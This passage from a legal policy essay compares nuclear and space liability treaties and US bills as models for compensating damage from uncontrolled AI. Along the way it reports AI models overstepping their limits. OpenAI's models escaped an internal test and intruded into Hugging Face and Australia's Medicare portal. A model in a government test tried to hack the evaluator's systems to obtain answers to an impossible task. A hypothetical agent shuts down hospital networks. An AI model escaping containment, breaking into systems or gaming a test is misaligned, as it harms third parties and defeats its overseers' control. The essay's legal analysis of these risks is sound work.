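| From €1.5 billion to €2 billion | Nobody is obliged to pay under the conventions | €500 million unpaid |

The victims would receive three-quarters of their losses in total, and national law decides how to divide the money. If the court cut every award by the same proportion, a farmer who had lost €100,000 would get €75,000. The World Nuclear Association says there is at least a tacit acceptance that the installation state would pay the rest, as governments do after other disasters, but a victim could not enforce a tacit acceptance in court.

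The result depends heavily on where the accident happens. In Germany, the operator has unlimited liability and must provide €2.5 billion of security, so it would owe all €2 billion of the damage and should be able to pay. Turkey has joined the Paris Convention but not the Brussels Convention. If Turkish law also required only the Paris minimum of €700 million, the guaranteed money would leave €1.3 billion unpaid.

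Governments agreed on these sums in 2004, but they took effect only on 1 January 2022, after every member had ratified. During those eighteen years, the Paris and Brussels conventions together guaranteed at most SDR 300 million. AI companies release new models every few months, so an AI treaty with fixed sums and the same amendment rule could be badly out of date before its first revision took effect.

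The Vienna system offers less. Its original form let a state limit an operator's liability to as little as $5 million. A 1997 protocol raised this minimum to SDR 300 million, about €370 million at the May 2020 exchange rate given by the IAEA. If the €2 billion accident happened in a country that guaranteed only this minimum, more than €1.6 billion would remain unpaid.

In the same year governments also adopted the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage*, which any state can join. Its members must make SDR 300 million available under their own law, and they promise to contribute to an international fund if damage from an accident exceeds that sum. More than 90 per cent of the contributions come from states that generate nuclear power, in proportion to their capacity. The convention reserves half of the fund for damage outside the state where the installation is located,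 which is unusual among these treaties.

The IAEA estimates that the fund could provide a further SDR 300 million if enough states joined. The treaty had twelve members by April 2026. The main contribution is SDR 300 per megawatt of thermal capacity, and the treaty needed members with a combined capacity of at least 400,000 megawatts to enter into force. That minimum would yield SDR 120 million, less than half the estimate.

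At first, victims in a Vienna Convention state generally had no claim under the Paris Convention after an accident in a Paris state, and the same was true in reverse. Under the 1988 Joint Protocol, adopted two years after Chernobyl, victims in one system can claim under the other if both countries have joined the protocol.

### The American forerunner

As Tran recounts, American companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors because the worst accident could cost more than they owned, and private insurers would cover only a small part of that cost. In 1957 Congress therefore passed the Price-Anderson Act, which combined private insurance with a federal promise to pay.

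The 1957 act left liability to the law of each American state, under which a victim might still have to prove negligence. Tran's statement that it imposed strict liability on reactor operators is therefore wrong, and the statement that it made the federal government the final guarantor also needs correcting. In 1966 Congress made operators give up certain defences, including that they were not at fault, but only in what the statute calls an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the worst at an American nuclear power plant, did not qualify.

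The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million, the sum of the $60 million of cover that insurers offered and up to $500 million from the federal government. Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry.

Today each US operator buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country has to contribute up to $158 million for each of its reactors, in annual instalments of no more than $24.7 million. According to the World Nuclear Association, the insurance and these contributions together provide about $15.5 billion at no cost to taxpayers, roughly ten times the total under the Paris and Brussels conventions. If that were not enough, victims would depend on Congress to decide what to do.

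Channelling also works differently in the United States. A victim can still sue a supplier, but the operator's cover pays if the supplier loses. Lawyers call this economic channelling. The drafters of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation made an exception for it so that the United States could join.

American insurers have paid a little over $150 million in claims and legal costs since 1957, about $71 million of it for litigation over Three Mile Island. All of it came from the first layer, so the second is untested. Critics call the cap a subsidy, because operators would otherwise pay for more insurance. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that it probably amounted to less than 1 per cent of the cost of power from new plants.

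### Chernobyl and Fukushima

After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe. Several governments restricted the sale of milk, vegetables or meat and compensated their own farmers. The Soviet Union paid no compensation to other countries. It belonged to neither nuclear liability convention, and no government brought a formal claim against it, though some reserved the right to.

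The Soviet Union, which had joined the Space Liability Convention, paid Canada for the Cosmos 954 crash five years before Chernobyl. This is only weak evidence that a treaty helps, because Canada's claim was also far smaller and easier to settle than claims from half of Europe would have been. Even if the Soviet Union had belonged to the Vienna Convention, that might not have changed much, because the minimum liability was $5 million and most of the affected Western countries belonged to the Paris system or to neither.

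When the Fukushima disaster happened in March 2011, Japan had not joined any of the conventions but had similar rules of its own. Japanese law made the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (Tepco), exclusively liable, regardless of fault and without a ceiling. The government could have excused Tepco on the ground of "a grave natural disaster of an exceptional character" but did not, even though an earthquake and tsunami that killed about 19,500 people would seem to fit that description.

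By late 2025 the people who had to leave the area around Fukushima Daiichi had received more than ¥11 trillion in compensation, about $70 billion at the exchange rate of the time. That excludes the expense of dismantling the reactors. The law had required Tepco to have financial security of ¥120 billion, about 1 per cent of that compensation. In August 2011 the Japanese insurance pool announced that it would not renew Tepco's cover, so the company had to deposit the ¥120 billion itself.

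Tepco could not have paid the compensation on its own. The government set up an institution to get money to victims quickly and financed it with special bonds, up to a limit that is now ¥13.5 trillion. Tepco and Japan's other nuclear operators pay contributions to the institution, which took a controlling stake in Tepco in 2012. Japan's Board of Audit found in 2022 that repayment could take up to 42 years, and Tepco's annual contribution had fallen from ¥70 billion to ¥40 billion. The state has therefore advanced most of the money, which the operators, and ultimately their customers, are supposed to repay.

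The World Nuclear Association blames much of the bill on the government, which kept people out of areas where the association considers the radiation harmless. The association has an obvious interest in saying so, but the cost of an accident does depend partly on how cautiously officials respond. A government that shut down hospital networks to contain an AI agent could also cause larger losses than the agent did.

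Victims fared better after a smaller Japanese accident in 1999, when an uncontrolled nuclear reaction at a fuel plant in Tokaimura led to about ¥14.5 billion in compensation. Insurance covered only ¥1 billion, and the operator's parent company, Sumitomo, paid the rest. In both cases the insurance was far too small, and the victims were paid because a richer party backed the operator.

### The case for an AI version

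Under an AI treaty modelled on the Paris Convention, the United States would designate OpenAI as the operator of its models, and Australia would bring its claim over the Medicare portal against the company. An equivalent of Article 16bis would leave Australia free to argue separately that American officials had failed to supervise the company.

For many victims, this would be better than a treaty modelled on the Space Liability Convention. A foreign hospital could sue for itself without waiting for its government to take up the claim. The court's judgment would bind OpenAI, whereas a Claims Commission can normally only recommend a payment. American victims would have the same rights as foreign ones, so Hugging Face would be covered. But foreign victims would probably have to sue in the United States, and if the damage was large enough, the liability cap would limit their compensation.

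Governments might also find the nuclear model easier to accept, because they would promise to pay only a limited sum once the company and its insurer had paid, rather than take on the whole loss from the start. More than a dozen European states have made such a promise for nuclear power, including some without reactors.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a paper on managing the risks of frontier AI (the most capable models), calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines. The comparison is with civilian power plants, since nuclear weapons raise different problems. The paper concedes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear than those of a nuclear accident, which matters a great deal to insurers, who have to price the risk.

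Trout (2024) makes the most detailed proposal, in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. Developers of frontier models would bear limited, strict and exclusive liability for "critical AI occurrences", Trout's term for events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. Lawmakers could define these events by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as critical infrastructure). The developer would lose most defences based on its own care or the victim's conduct, but could still argue that the victim had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. These exceptions resemble the American waiver of defences more than the Paris rules.

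Trout argues that companies should be liable, and does not propose making states liable to each other. The government would cover only risks that private insurers cannot cover at all, through reinsurance or an indemnity. The proposal does not deal with foreign victims, so a treaty would have to add the single court, the equal treatment and the duty to enforce judgments.

Insurance would be compulsory partly because a company cannot pay out more than it owns, however large its liability. The leading developers may also be those that most underestimate the danger, because they invest where more cautious rivals hold back. A premium makes them pay for part of the risk in advance, at a price someone else sets. Compulsory cover also stops safer companies from dropping out and leaving insurers with the worst risks.

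Trout hopes above all that insurers will act as regulators. Catastrophes are too rare for an insurer to calculate premiums from past claims, so it has to study how an accident could happen and inspect its customers. Insurers in a competitive market often neglect this work because their rivals can use the results for free. But a risk this large would force them to pool their money, and the pool would have no rivals to use its results. American nuclear insurers work this way, through a single pool that provides the operators' liability cover, sends engineers to inspect the plants and shares its recommendations with the operators.

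The nuclear industry also inspects itself. American operators must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to get cover from the mutual company that insures their plants against damage. In one case, the institute told a power company's board and the federal regulator about warnings that managers had ignored, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Trout admits that this depended on more than insurance. The operators also shared a fragile public reputation, put pressure on one another, and knew that the government could step in at any time.

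These examples make the prediction plausible, but AI would be harder to inspect. A reactor stays in one place and works in much the same way for decades, so an engineer who visits it every year learns what to look for. An AI developer may replace its leading model several times between two annual inspections. OpenAI's models got out during an internal test, so an insurer would need access to research prototypes as well as products. An insurer could make that access a condition of the policy, while a foreign victim has no way to demand it.

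A second difficulty is that the proposed cap far exceeds what insurers might cover. Trout wants it set well above what a developer could pay, and suggests that raising it beyond $200 billion would probably not make companies more careful. That is about thirteen times the total under the Price-Anderson Act. According to the World Nuclear Association, insurers have suggested that they could offer another $10–15 billion of catastrophe cover to nuclear operators, whose industry they have known for almost seventy years. Even if they offered AI developers the same amount, most of a $200 billion loss would fall on the company and then, if it went bankrupt, on the state or the victims.

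Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, called in November 2025 for governments to require AI companies to buy nuclear-style insurance, according to a Financial Times report that Tran cites. His proposal also concerns companies rather than states.

Tran finds much to learn from the nuclear model but is more doubtful about moving it to AI. Strict liability and a single place to claim would spare victims from working out which company in a long chain was at fault. Layers of private, national and international money could cover losses that no insurer would take on alone. But governments would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, and countries with small AI industries might refuse to pay for mistakes made elsewhere. High minimum sums could also shut out countries with little capital or weak insurance markets.

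The nuclear treaties offer a partial model for an AI fund. The Paris Convention protects victims in countries without nuclear installations even if those countries never join or pay anything. Contributions to the supplementary fund depend mostly on nuclear capacity, and an AI fund could use a measure such as each country's computing power for training large models. The United States and China would then pay most of the cost if they joined, but China has not joined any of the nuclear liability conventions.

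Tran's strongest objection concerns channelling. A nuclear plant has one operator, normally a large company. An AI product may combine one company's model with another's data and a third's software, and the firm that sells it to the public may be a start-up in a poor country. If the treaty channelled claims to that start-up, victims would get very little. If it channelled them to the developer of the underlying model, the developer would pay for damage caused by changes it had not made and might not know about. Tran considers the problem close to insoluble in practice.

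Nuclear law's way of assigning liability seems workable for the most capable AI models. A public authority designates the operator in advance, so a court doesn't have to determine who contributed most to an accident. A government could do the same for the few companies that train frontier models and run them on computers they control. When one company hands a model over to another, a treaty could follow the rule for nuclear transport and let liability pass by written contract, but only to a company with a real economic interest and enough insurance. That would stop a developer from moving the risk to a subsidiary with no assets. It would not work for an open-weight model, which anyone can download without signing a contract.

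The treaty would also need a threshold. The Paris Convention covers only exceptional risks. It excludes radioactive materials made for hospitals and factories because they are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and ordinary insurers already cover them. Trout's definition would work similarly. Unless Australia could show that the intrusion into the Medicare portal might easily have caused a catastrophe, the incident would fall outside the treaty, leaving Australia in the same position as if there were no treaty.

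A low threshold would help more victims, but it would weaken the case for capping developers' liability. Governments limited nuclear liability because companies would not build reactors without protection, whereas AI companies have built their models without any. Trout answers that uncapped premiums for catastrophic risks would be prohibitive and that AI may bring large benefits to society. That argument does not apply to an ordinary break-in, which a company can pay for out of its revenue.

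## The view that AI developers, not states, should be strictly liable

The simplest rule for damage by uncontrolled AI would make the developer pay for all of it, without proof of fault and without help from the state. Supporters of this rule reason that the developer chose to run the risk, expects to profit from it, and can do more than anyone else to reduce it. They object that if public money paid first, the company would keep the profit while taxpayers covered part of the cost. Desai, in *‘Strict liability’*, argues for moving the risk from the public to the companies that hope to profit from AI. Trout accepts much of this reasoning but would cap what a developer owes. The proposals below have no cap, concern domestic law, and would not make any state pay.

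Making AI companies liable also appeals to some opponents of regulation. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, think existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. Legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or how to divide responsibility between the developer and the customer who instructs the model. Supporters of strict liability therefore want to change the law.

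### Abnormally dangerous activities

American law normally requires an accident victim to prove negligence, but makes an exception for activities it classes as abnormally dangerous, or ultrahazardous. If rubble from dynamite blasting hits a passer-by, whoever did the blasting must pay, however careful they were. The rule goes back to an English case of the 1860s, in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine.

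The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often guide US courts, sets two conditions for imposing strict liability on a dangerous activity. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Driving kills many people, but almost everyone does it, so a crash victim normally has to prove negligence.

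Gabriel Weil, the law professor who commented on the Hugging Face incident, is the best-known advocate of adding frontier AI to the category. His *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to blasting and to keeping a pet tiger. Only a few companies train such models, so the activity is uncommon even though many people use them. It is more controversial whether the risk remains significant despite reasonable care. Weil thinks the evidence supports the view that it does, because developers cannot yet reliably make a model do only what they intend.

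In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the companies' own descriptions of their models, which are getting better at breaking into computers and have imperfect safeguards. He cites a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which a model tried to break into the institute's systems to find the answers to an impossible task.

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most when a company has been careful. To prove negligence, a claimant usually has to identify a precaution that the company should have taken. If nobody in the industry knows how to contain a certain kind of model, there may be no such precaution, in which case the company pays nothing. Under strict liability it would pay, which gives it a reason to look for new precautions or postpone a dangerous test. Liability works poorly when harm can't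 be traced to its source, but in a commentary for LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, Weil writes that harm from AI will probably be traceable to particular systems and their makers.

A court might still refuse to extend the category. Weil concedes that applying it to any software project would be a substantial innovation, and Porcaro acknowledges that judges have traditionally used it for injuries and property damage, not for data theft or financial loss. Judges may also decide that negligence law is adequate. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to hold a chemical manufacturer strictly liable for a toxic leak from a railway tank car, because it saw no reason to doubt that ordinary care could prevent such leaks. OpenAI could use that ruling against a strict liability claim if better isolation of its test machines would have contained its models. But it would in effect be arguing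 that the accident was preventable, which would help anyone suing it for negligence.

In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026), Weil proposed three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. These two aims call for different remedies. An employer must generally pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it supervised them well. A similar rule for AI agents would cover an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face without requiring a court to decide whether AI development is abnormally dangerous.

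Catastrophic risk is harder to deal with, because nobody can collect full damages from a company that the accident has bankrupted. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil proposed letting people sue over nearly catastrophic accidents for punitive damages on top of the actual loss.

### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a model bill for American state legislatures on 24 July 2026, three days after OpenAI announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face. In *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, Tsalidis proposes that a legislature declare the development, training and release of a frontier model to be abnormally dangerous, so that courts would not have to decide whether they are.

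The bill applies to a company that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model and has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take almost four months to do that many. The figure is provisional, and each legislature could choose its own. The threshold protects small firms, but it would become less useful if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation.

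Liability applies only to catastrophic harm, which the bill defines as any of the following:

- the death of at least 100 people;
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people;
- property damage of more than $1 billion within twelve months;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or of something else whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the state's security, economy, health or safety.

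Deaths and injuries from separate events count together if models from one developer cause them within twelve months, so many small accidents could amount to a catastrophe.

Suppose one frontier developer trains a model, a second develops it further, and a software firm installs it in a hospital network. The model then shuts the network down. The hospitals could claim their entire loss from either developer, as a victim of a falling satellite can from any launching state. The developer that paid could recover a share from the other, based on how much each contributed to the harm. The software firm would owe nothing under the bill, though the hospitals could still sue it under other laws. Channelling in nuclear law would normally protect such a firm from those claims too.

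A developer could not use its contracts to shift the cost to the software firm either. The Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that frontier companies routinely make smaller businesses accept responsibility for models they can hardly test or repair. The bill voids such terms and overrides those that limit liability or force victims into private arbitration.

Under the model bill, a developer could not escape liability by showing that its AI model had acted on its own, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, or that the AI had intentions. The bill's rationale is that people designed, trained and released the AI, so any catastrophe it causes is a consequence of their decisions. California's AB 316 has a similar rule, but a claimant still needs some other ground for liability, such as negligence, whereas the model bill would require only proof that a frontier model caused catastrophic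 harm.

The rule for open-weight models is narrower. A developer that releases a model's weights would be liable for five years, and only for reasonably foreseeable harm. A court would then have to decide what harm the developer could have predicted, which is close to the fault inquiry that the rest of the bill avoids.

The recorded damage to Hugging Face and Medicare falls well short of the bill's definition of catastrophe, so neither would have had a claim under it. The bill leaves existing law in place for smaller accidents. A companion proposal from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would instead treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. A claimant would have to show that the model was defective, and the court would consider the developer's testing, safety measures and means of control.

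The catastrophe bill's more serious weakness is that it requires no insurance and creates no fund, even though Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, warns that a single failure could cause more harm than any insurer can absorb. Victims would have a strong claim, but the company might be unable to pay it. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on American liability law, recommends strict liability for some kinds of AI harm and compulsory insurance for certain uses. That would protect victims better, up to the limit of what insurers will cover.

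### Proposals in Congress

The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious federal proposal. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The intrusion at Hugging Face fits that description well, since OpenAI had not told its models to attack anyone.

The act is still a discussion draft. Two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November 2026 and asked for comments, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline for Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would let states adopt stronger protections, which would leave room for the Future of Life Institute's bill. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so if Congress passed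 it in January 2027, they would not apply until July 2028.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has a separate draft, the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm.

### Objections to strict liability for developers

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe oppose strict liability. Abungu and co-authors advise AI safety advocates to stop pressing for it and to work out what duties developers should have. They think it is unfair to make a company pay for damage regardless of the precautions it took, since nobody can yet guarantee how a model will behave. In their view, sufficiently demanding duties would encourage as much caution as strict liability. They also reject the argument that AI is too technical for courts to judge, because courts already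 assess complicated engineering and medical evidence.

For accidents without malicious intent, Abungu and co-authors would keep fault liability but reverse the burden of proof, so the developer would have to show that it had been careful. This would solve much of the evidence problem, because the company that holds the test records would lose if it could not justify its conduct. But if a careful developer's model destroyed a hospital's records, the hospital would bear the loss. Abungu and co-authors consider it unfair to make a company pay when it did nothing wrong. The hospital did nothing wrong either, and it had no say in the risk and no share of the profit, so the case for making the developer pay seems stronger.

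Abungu and co-authors also criticise the comparison with older dangers, because experts agree about the risks of dynamite and nuclear power, which have already caused accidents, but disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 weaken this objection but do not remove it, because the recorded harm was small. They add that AI acts autonomously, unlike trains, cars or nuclear power. This point is weaker, because tigers also act autonomously, and the law makes their owners strictly liable partly for that reason.

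Finally, Abungu and co-authors argue that strict liability is politically unlikely. They give it less than a 15 per cent chance of success, because governments want to win the AI race and experts disagree about the danger. They note that even the European Commission chose a modified form of fault liability in its draft AI Liability Directive. The Commission has since withdrawn that milder proposal too, and Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for legislation after the recent incidents. Abungu and co-authors had allowed that harmful events might improve the prospects of strict liability, and a liability clause now has a Republican sponsor in Congress. But the clause is still only in a discussion draft, and their pessimism may yet prove justified.

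Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas favoured a federal moratorium on AI regulation by US states, arguing that a patchwork of state liability rules would slow innovation and hurt smaller companies. He also thought it too early to rely on ordinary liability law, because the norms for AI are still forming. Weil (2025) replies in *The case for AI liability* that a moratorium would remove emerging forms of accountability and put nothing in their place. Unsettled norms are also less of a problem for strict liability than for negligence, because only negligence depends on a standard of reasonable care. The Future of Life Institute's bill exempts smaller companies unless they have carried out a very large training run.

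The argument about innovation is stronger for benefits that developers cannot charge for. If a model helps scientists find a new drug, patients gain far more than the developer earns in fees. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes but keeps only a fraction of the benefit may not do as much useful work as society would want. Restricting strict liability to catastrophes reduces this effect, because a company would owe nothing extra for ordinary mistakes.

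The newsletter Hyperdimensional expresses doubt that liability does much to make companies safer, citing a wide empirical literature. Even if that is right, strict liability would compensate victims, provided they can enforce a claim against the company and it has the money.

### Suing a foreign developer

Suppose an American developer's agent disables a network of Australian hospitals and causes $2 billion of property damage. The Future of Life Institute's bill would let anyone who suffers catastrophic harm sue, including foreign victims. It applies if the model was available in the enacting state or if someone used it from there, even when all the harm occurred abroad. But the hospitals could rely on the bill only if an American state where the model was available or used had passed it. Australia cannot make a state such as California pass the bill, or stop it from later repealing the law.

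The hospitals would find it easier to sue at home, but an Australian court would normally apply Australian law to damage in Australia. In 1994 the country's High Court absorbed the separate strict liability rule for dangerous activities into negligence. The hospitals would therefore have to prove fault unless product liability law covered the loss.

A US court might dismiss a suit by foreign victims against an AI developer and leave them to sue in their own country. In 1976 a small American-made aircraft crashed in Scotland, killing all six people on board. The passengers' representative sued the manufacturers in the United States, partly because Scottish law did not offer strict liability. In 1981 the US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the case because Scotland was the more suitable place to hear it.

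This problem remains even when a government brings the claim. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, India sued the American company Union Carbide in New York. An American judge sent the case to India, where the government claimed more than $3 billion in 1986 and settled for $470 million in 1989.

An Australian judgment would be worth little if the developer had no assets in Australia. The hospitals would have to ask for enforcement from an American court, which could refuse if it decided that the Australian court had no jurisdiction over the company. Enforcement in China would require a treaty or proof of reciprocity between Australia and China.

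The developer might also be insolvent. If it had $5 billion in assets and owed victims $20 billion, they would receive at most 25 cents on the dollar, and less if banks had a prior claim on those assets. The Future of Life Institute's bill extends liability to a parent company that manages the model's development, but not to passive investors, who could keep any profits they had already taken out.

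A developer owned by or part of a foreign government might claim immunity from a lawsuit. Many countries deny immunity for commercial activities, which would probably include selling access to a chatbot. Immunity would be much harder to overcome if the damage came from a military laboratory's experiment. Even if the claimant won, most of the foreign state's property might be protected from seizure.

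These difficulties are the main argument for involving states. A treaty on the liability of private companies could deal with some of them by choosing a court and requiring other countries to enforce its judgments, as the Paris Convention does, but it could not get money out of a bankrupt developer. The developer's home state can still tax and borrow after the company has collapsed, and if a treaty makes that state liable, the victim's government can claim from it directly.

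This argument supports making the state pay only after the developer has exhausted its own assets. Supporters of developer liability could accept that without giving up their main principle. If the state owns the developer, their reasoning leads to state liability anyway, because the state chose the risk and expects the profit.

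## The view that states should answer only for a lack of care

Governments have usually wanted less liability than a launching state bears. On the most widely accepted view, a state must supervise dangerous activities on its territory with reasonable care, and it pays for damage abroad only if its failure to do so caused the damage.

The moral case starts from the idea that people should have to make good a loss only if they did something wrong. *Standards of Liability*, a chapter on international environmental law, explains that if the harm was a pure accident, there is no moral reason to move the loss from one innocent party to another. States and companies also do different jobs. A company runs the dangerous activity, while the state makes the rules and checks that the company follows them. On this reasoning, a state that did its own job properly should not have to pay for the damage.

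The practical argument for this view is that governments will not agree to anything stricter. The best evidence is a project that the International Law Commission worked on for 28 years.

### The International Law Commission's work from 1978 to 2006

The Commission had been studying state responsibility since 1955. In 1978 it opened a separate project on liability for lawful activities, because a state can act lawfully and carefully and still cause serious harm abroad. Pemmaraju (2023), the lawyer who led the project from 1997, recounts its history in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*.

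Robert Quentin-Baxter of New Zealand, the project's first leader, hoped that states would negotiate their own arrangements for each kind of danger. His outline gave a state duties to inform its neighbours and cooperate with them, but a neighbour would have no claim merely because the state neglected one of these duties. If harm followed, the two governments would settle the compensation by weighing one country's freedom to act against the other's right not to suffer harm. The victim would not have to prove fault but might not be compensated in full.

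Julio Barboza of Argentina took over in 1985 and at first proposed to make the state itself strictly liable. Opponents objected that the activities were lawful. This was true by definition, because the project covered only lawful activities, but the opponents were reluctant to make a state pay as though it had broken a rule.

Developing countries also worried about paying for risks they did not control. They had in mind the Bhopal gas leak, which came from an Indian plant controlled by an American corporation. If the gas had drifted into a neighbouring country, Barboza's rule would have made India pay for the damage, even though the company understood the danger far better than any Indian official. In 1989 Barboza suggested that a state should answer only if it "knew or had means of knowing" about the activity. He then added a presumption that the state did know, unless the evidence showed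 otherwise. These proposals did not satisfy the many developing countries whose economies were growing with the help of foreign companies.

By the mid-1990s Barboza had proposed that the operator should pay without proof of fault, and that the state should pay only if it had neglected its duty of care. The commentary on a complete 1996 draft, published by the United Nations, still held that lawful activities might give rise to liability for compensation and that victims should not have to bear the entire loss.

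When governments discussed the draft in 1997, Britain, Japan and the Czech Republic wanted the Commission to abandon its work on liability. A majority, including China, Brazil, Italy and Mexico, wanted it to finish. This weakens the claim that governments reject any international rule on paying for harm from lawful activities. But a government could want the work finished without agreeing to pay, and by then Barboza had moved strict liability from the state to the operator. The Commission completed its rules on prevention first and postponed the question of compensation.

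### What the two texts require

The *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* require the state where a dangerous activity takes place to take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm abroad, or at least to reduce the risk (Centre for International Law, 2001). The articles count a small chance of disastrous harm as a risk, which fits many people's fears about AI. But they cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", and an intrusion into a database may have none.

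If the articles did apply to the testing of a frontier model, the developer would need the government's permission before starting and before any major change. The government would have to assess the possible harm to other countries. If it found a significant risk, it would have to warn the states likely to be affected, send them the technical information, and wait up to six months for their replies before deciding whether to allow the test. Those states could insist on consultations but could not veto the test.

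This procedure suits a factory on a river better than an AI model. The people downstream of a factory live in one or two known countries, but an agent that escapes onto the internet could cause damage almost anywhere, so the government might have to consult most of the world. The developer might also have a better model before the six-month wait ends.

The articles' rule on emergencies fits better. It requires a state to notify the countries at risk without delay and by the quickest means it has. The American government would itself have had to warn Australia about the Medicare breach, so it would have needed to require OpenAI to report such breaches to it promptly.

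The second text, the International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006), deals with compensation. Under it, each state should make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance or other financial security. In appropriate cases, the state should also require an industry-wide fund. If these measures don't provide enough compensation, the state should "ensure that additional financial resources are made available".

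According to the commentary, that last phrase does not necessarily require the state itself to pay. A government could apparently comply by ordering the rest of the industry to contribute, as the United States does with its nuclear operators. The principles also assume that the state has met all its duties of prevention, and leave any claim for breach of those duties to the law of state responsibility. On the Commission's reading of existing treaties, states have accepted liability of their own essentially only for activities in outer space.

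The principles are not binding. The Commission recommended that governments turn the 2001 articles into a convention, according to the United Nations General Assembly's *Allocation of loss in the case of transboundary harm* (2006), but the United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* reports that no treaty had resulted by 2015. Pemmaraju nonetheless considers the main duties of prevention part of customary law because international courts have confirmed them.

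In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea set out when a state is liable for damage caused by a seabed mining company it sponsors. Companies need such a sponsor to mine beyond national waters. The state owes nothing if it took "all necessary and appropriate measures" to make the company comply with its obligations. If the state was careless, the claimant must still prove that the carelessness caused the damage. The state also does not have to cover whatever the company cannot pay.

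A mining company that causes $500 million of damage may have only $100 million. If the state that sponsored it was careful, the state owes nothing and $400 million remains unpaid. The chamber recognised that its ruling could leave such losses uncovered and suggested a trust fund. Victims of an insolvent AI developer would face the same shortfall, so the care standard needs compulsory insurance or a fund alongside it.

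### Why space was the exception

In 1972, governments accepted strict liability for damage from rockets, with no cap on compensation, though they later refused to accept it for damage from factories. Several circumstances made strict liability easier to accept for rockets, and only some of them apply to AI.

By late 1971 only six countries had put satellites into orbit with their own rockets, and the Soviet Union and the United States accounted for nearly all launches. The convention promised every other country compensation at almost no cost. Countries without rockets had also wanted a liability treaty in return for an agreement on rescuing astronauts and returning fallen space objects, which mainly helped the two space powers. The General Assembly approved that agreement in December 1967 and asked its space committee to finish a liability treaty urgently.

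The launching governments controlled the launches whose damage they were promising to pay for. They owned the rockets or decided who could use them, and could postpone a launch if something looked wrong. The Soviet Union had even wanted to reserve space for states, which made it hard to argue that somebody else should pay. Accidents on the ground had also been rare and inexpensive.

The promise was also hard to enforce, because a Claims Commission can normally only recommend a payment. Each superpower accepted unlimited liability knowing that no tribunal could order it to pay. This probably influenced their decision as much as the small number of accidents did.

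About 100 states belong to the Space Liability Convention. The nuclear treaties have fewer members, spread across the Vienna Convention (about 40 states), the Paris Convention (16) and the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (12). Four large powers differ most on nuclear energy.

| Country | Space Liability Convention | Nuclear liability treaties |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | Convention on Supplementary Compensation |
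| China | Member | None |
| Russia | Member | Vienna Convention, in its original 1963 form |
| India | Member | Convention on Supplementary Compensation |

All four have accepted absolute liability for damage their space objects do on the ground, but none has done so for damage from its nuclear plants. China has not even joined any treaty that would make plant operators compensate foreign victims. The table therefore gives some support to the view that space was a special case, although nobody since the 1960s has asked these governments to accept a similar rule for nuclear power.

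The United States and China have most of the strongest AI developers, much as two countries led the space race. But AI accidents seem to be far more frequent than space accidents, and private companies rather than officials in Washington decide when to test a model. A government that signed an AI version of the 1972 Space Liability Convention would therefore pay for damage from conduct it does not direct.

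Developing countries made the same complaint about foreign companies in the 1980s, but it is less persuasive coming from the United States. India could not easily supervise the design decisions of an American corporation. The US government's lack of control over its own AI companies is largely a policy choice, because it could require them to report every serious incident and admit inspectors, and it employs or can hire people who would understand what they found.

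### What existing law already requires of states

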